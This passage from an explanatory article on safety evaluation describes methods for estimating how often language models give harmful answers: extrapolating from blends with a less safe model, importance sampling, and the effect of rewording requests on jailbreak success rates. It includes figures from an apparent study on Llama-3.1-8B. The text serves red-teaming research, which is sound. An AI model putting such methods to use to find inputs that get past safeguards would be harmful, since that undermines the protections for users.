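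### Extrapolating from a mixed model

An evaluator can also create a series of models between the target and a less safe version by blending their scores for each next token. Successes are common when the target's share of the blend is small and become rarer as it increases. Suppose the success rate is 40% when the target's share is 0.4, 4% at 0.6 and 0.4% at 0.8. On a logarithmic scale, these points form a straight line that reaches 0.04% for the target alone. The method needs no importance weights, so long responses do not make it unstable. But the line may not stay straight where successes are too rare to check.

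The less safe version also has to fail in the same way as the target. In the earlier example, the target gives harmful answers of kind A eight times in a million and of kind B twice in a million. If the less safe version often gives kind B but never kind A, only kind B becomes more common in the blends. Extrapolating the fitted line to the target would then give a rate of two in a million, a fifth of the true rate. Importance sampling with the same less safe version would miss kind A too. But if that version occasionally produced kind A, a single very large weight might reveal the problem, while the fitted line would not.

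### What an accurate rate leaves unknown

Knowing the exact success rate of each of the 500 requests in the running example would show which ones are risky, but not why they succeed. If only two can ever succeed, a probe still has just two examples from which to learn what successful requests have in common.

The responses these methods collect are only partly useful. Importance sampling produces many harmful responses, but they come from a model with altered activations, and a probe trained on those activations might learn to recognise the alteration. Running the responses through the original model avoids this, though a few large importance weights could then dominate the training. The weighted ensemble's successes come from the original model, but many of them begin with the same text. In the earlier illustration, all six successes continue one of two unfinished responses, so they provide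 less information than six independent successes would.

The success rate for one request may also differ greatly from the rate for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues used Grok 3 to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated success rate was 1.4 in 10 million with the original wording and 0.14% with the riskiest rewording, about 10,000 times as high. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. In 100 responses to each of 100 requests, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their riskiest rewordings.

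If rewording alone can change a rate that much, a new kind of attack could change it further. SABER and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues extrapolate from attacks an evaluator has already sampled, and importance sampling and splitting estimate rates for inputs or input distributions the evaluator has already chosen. None of these methods gives a probability for an attack nobody has tried.
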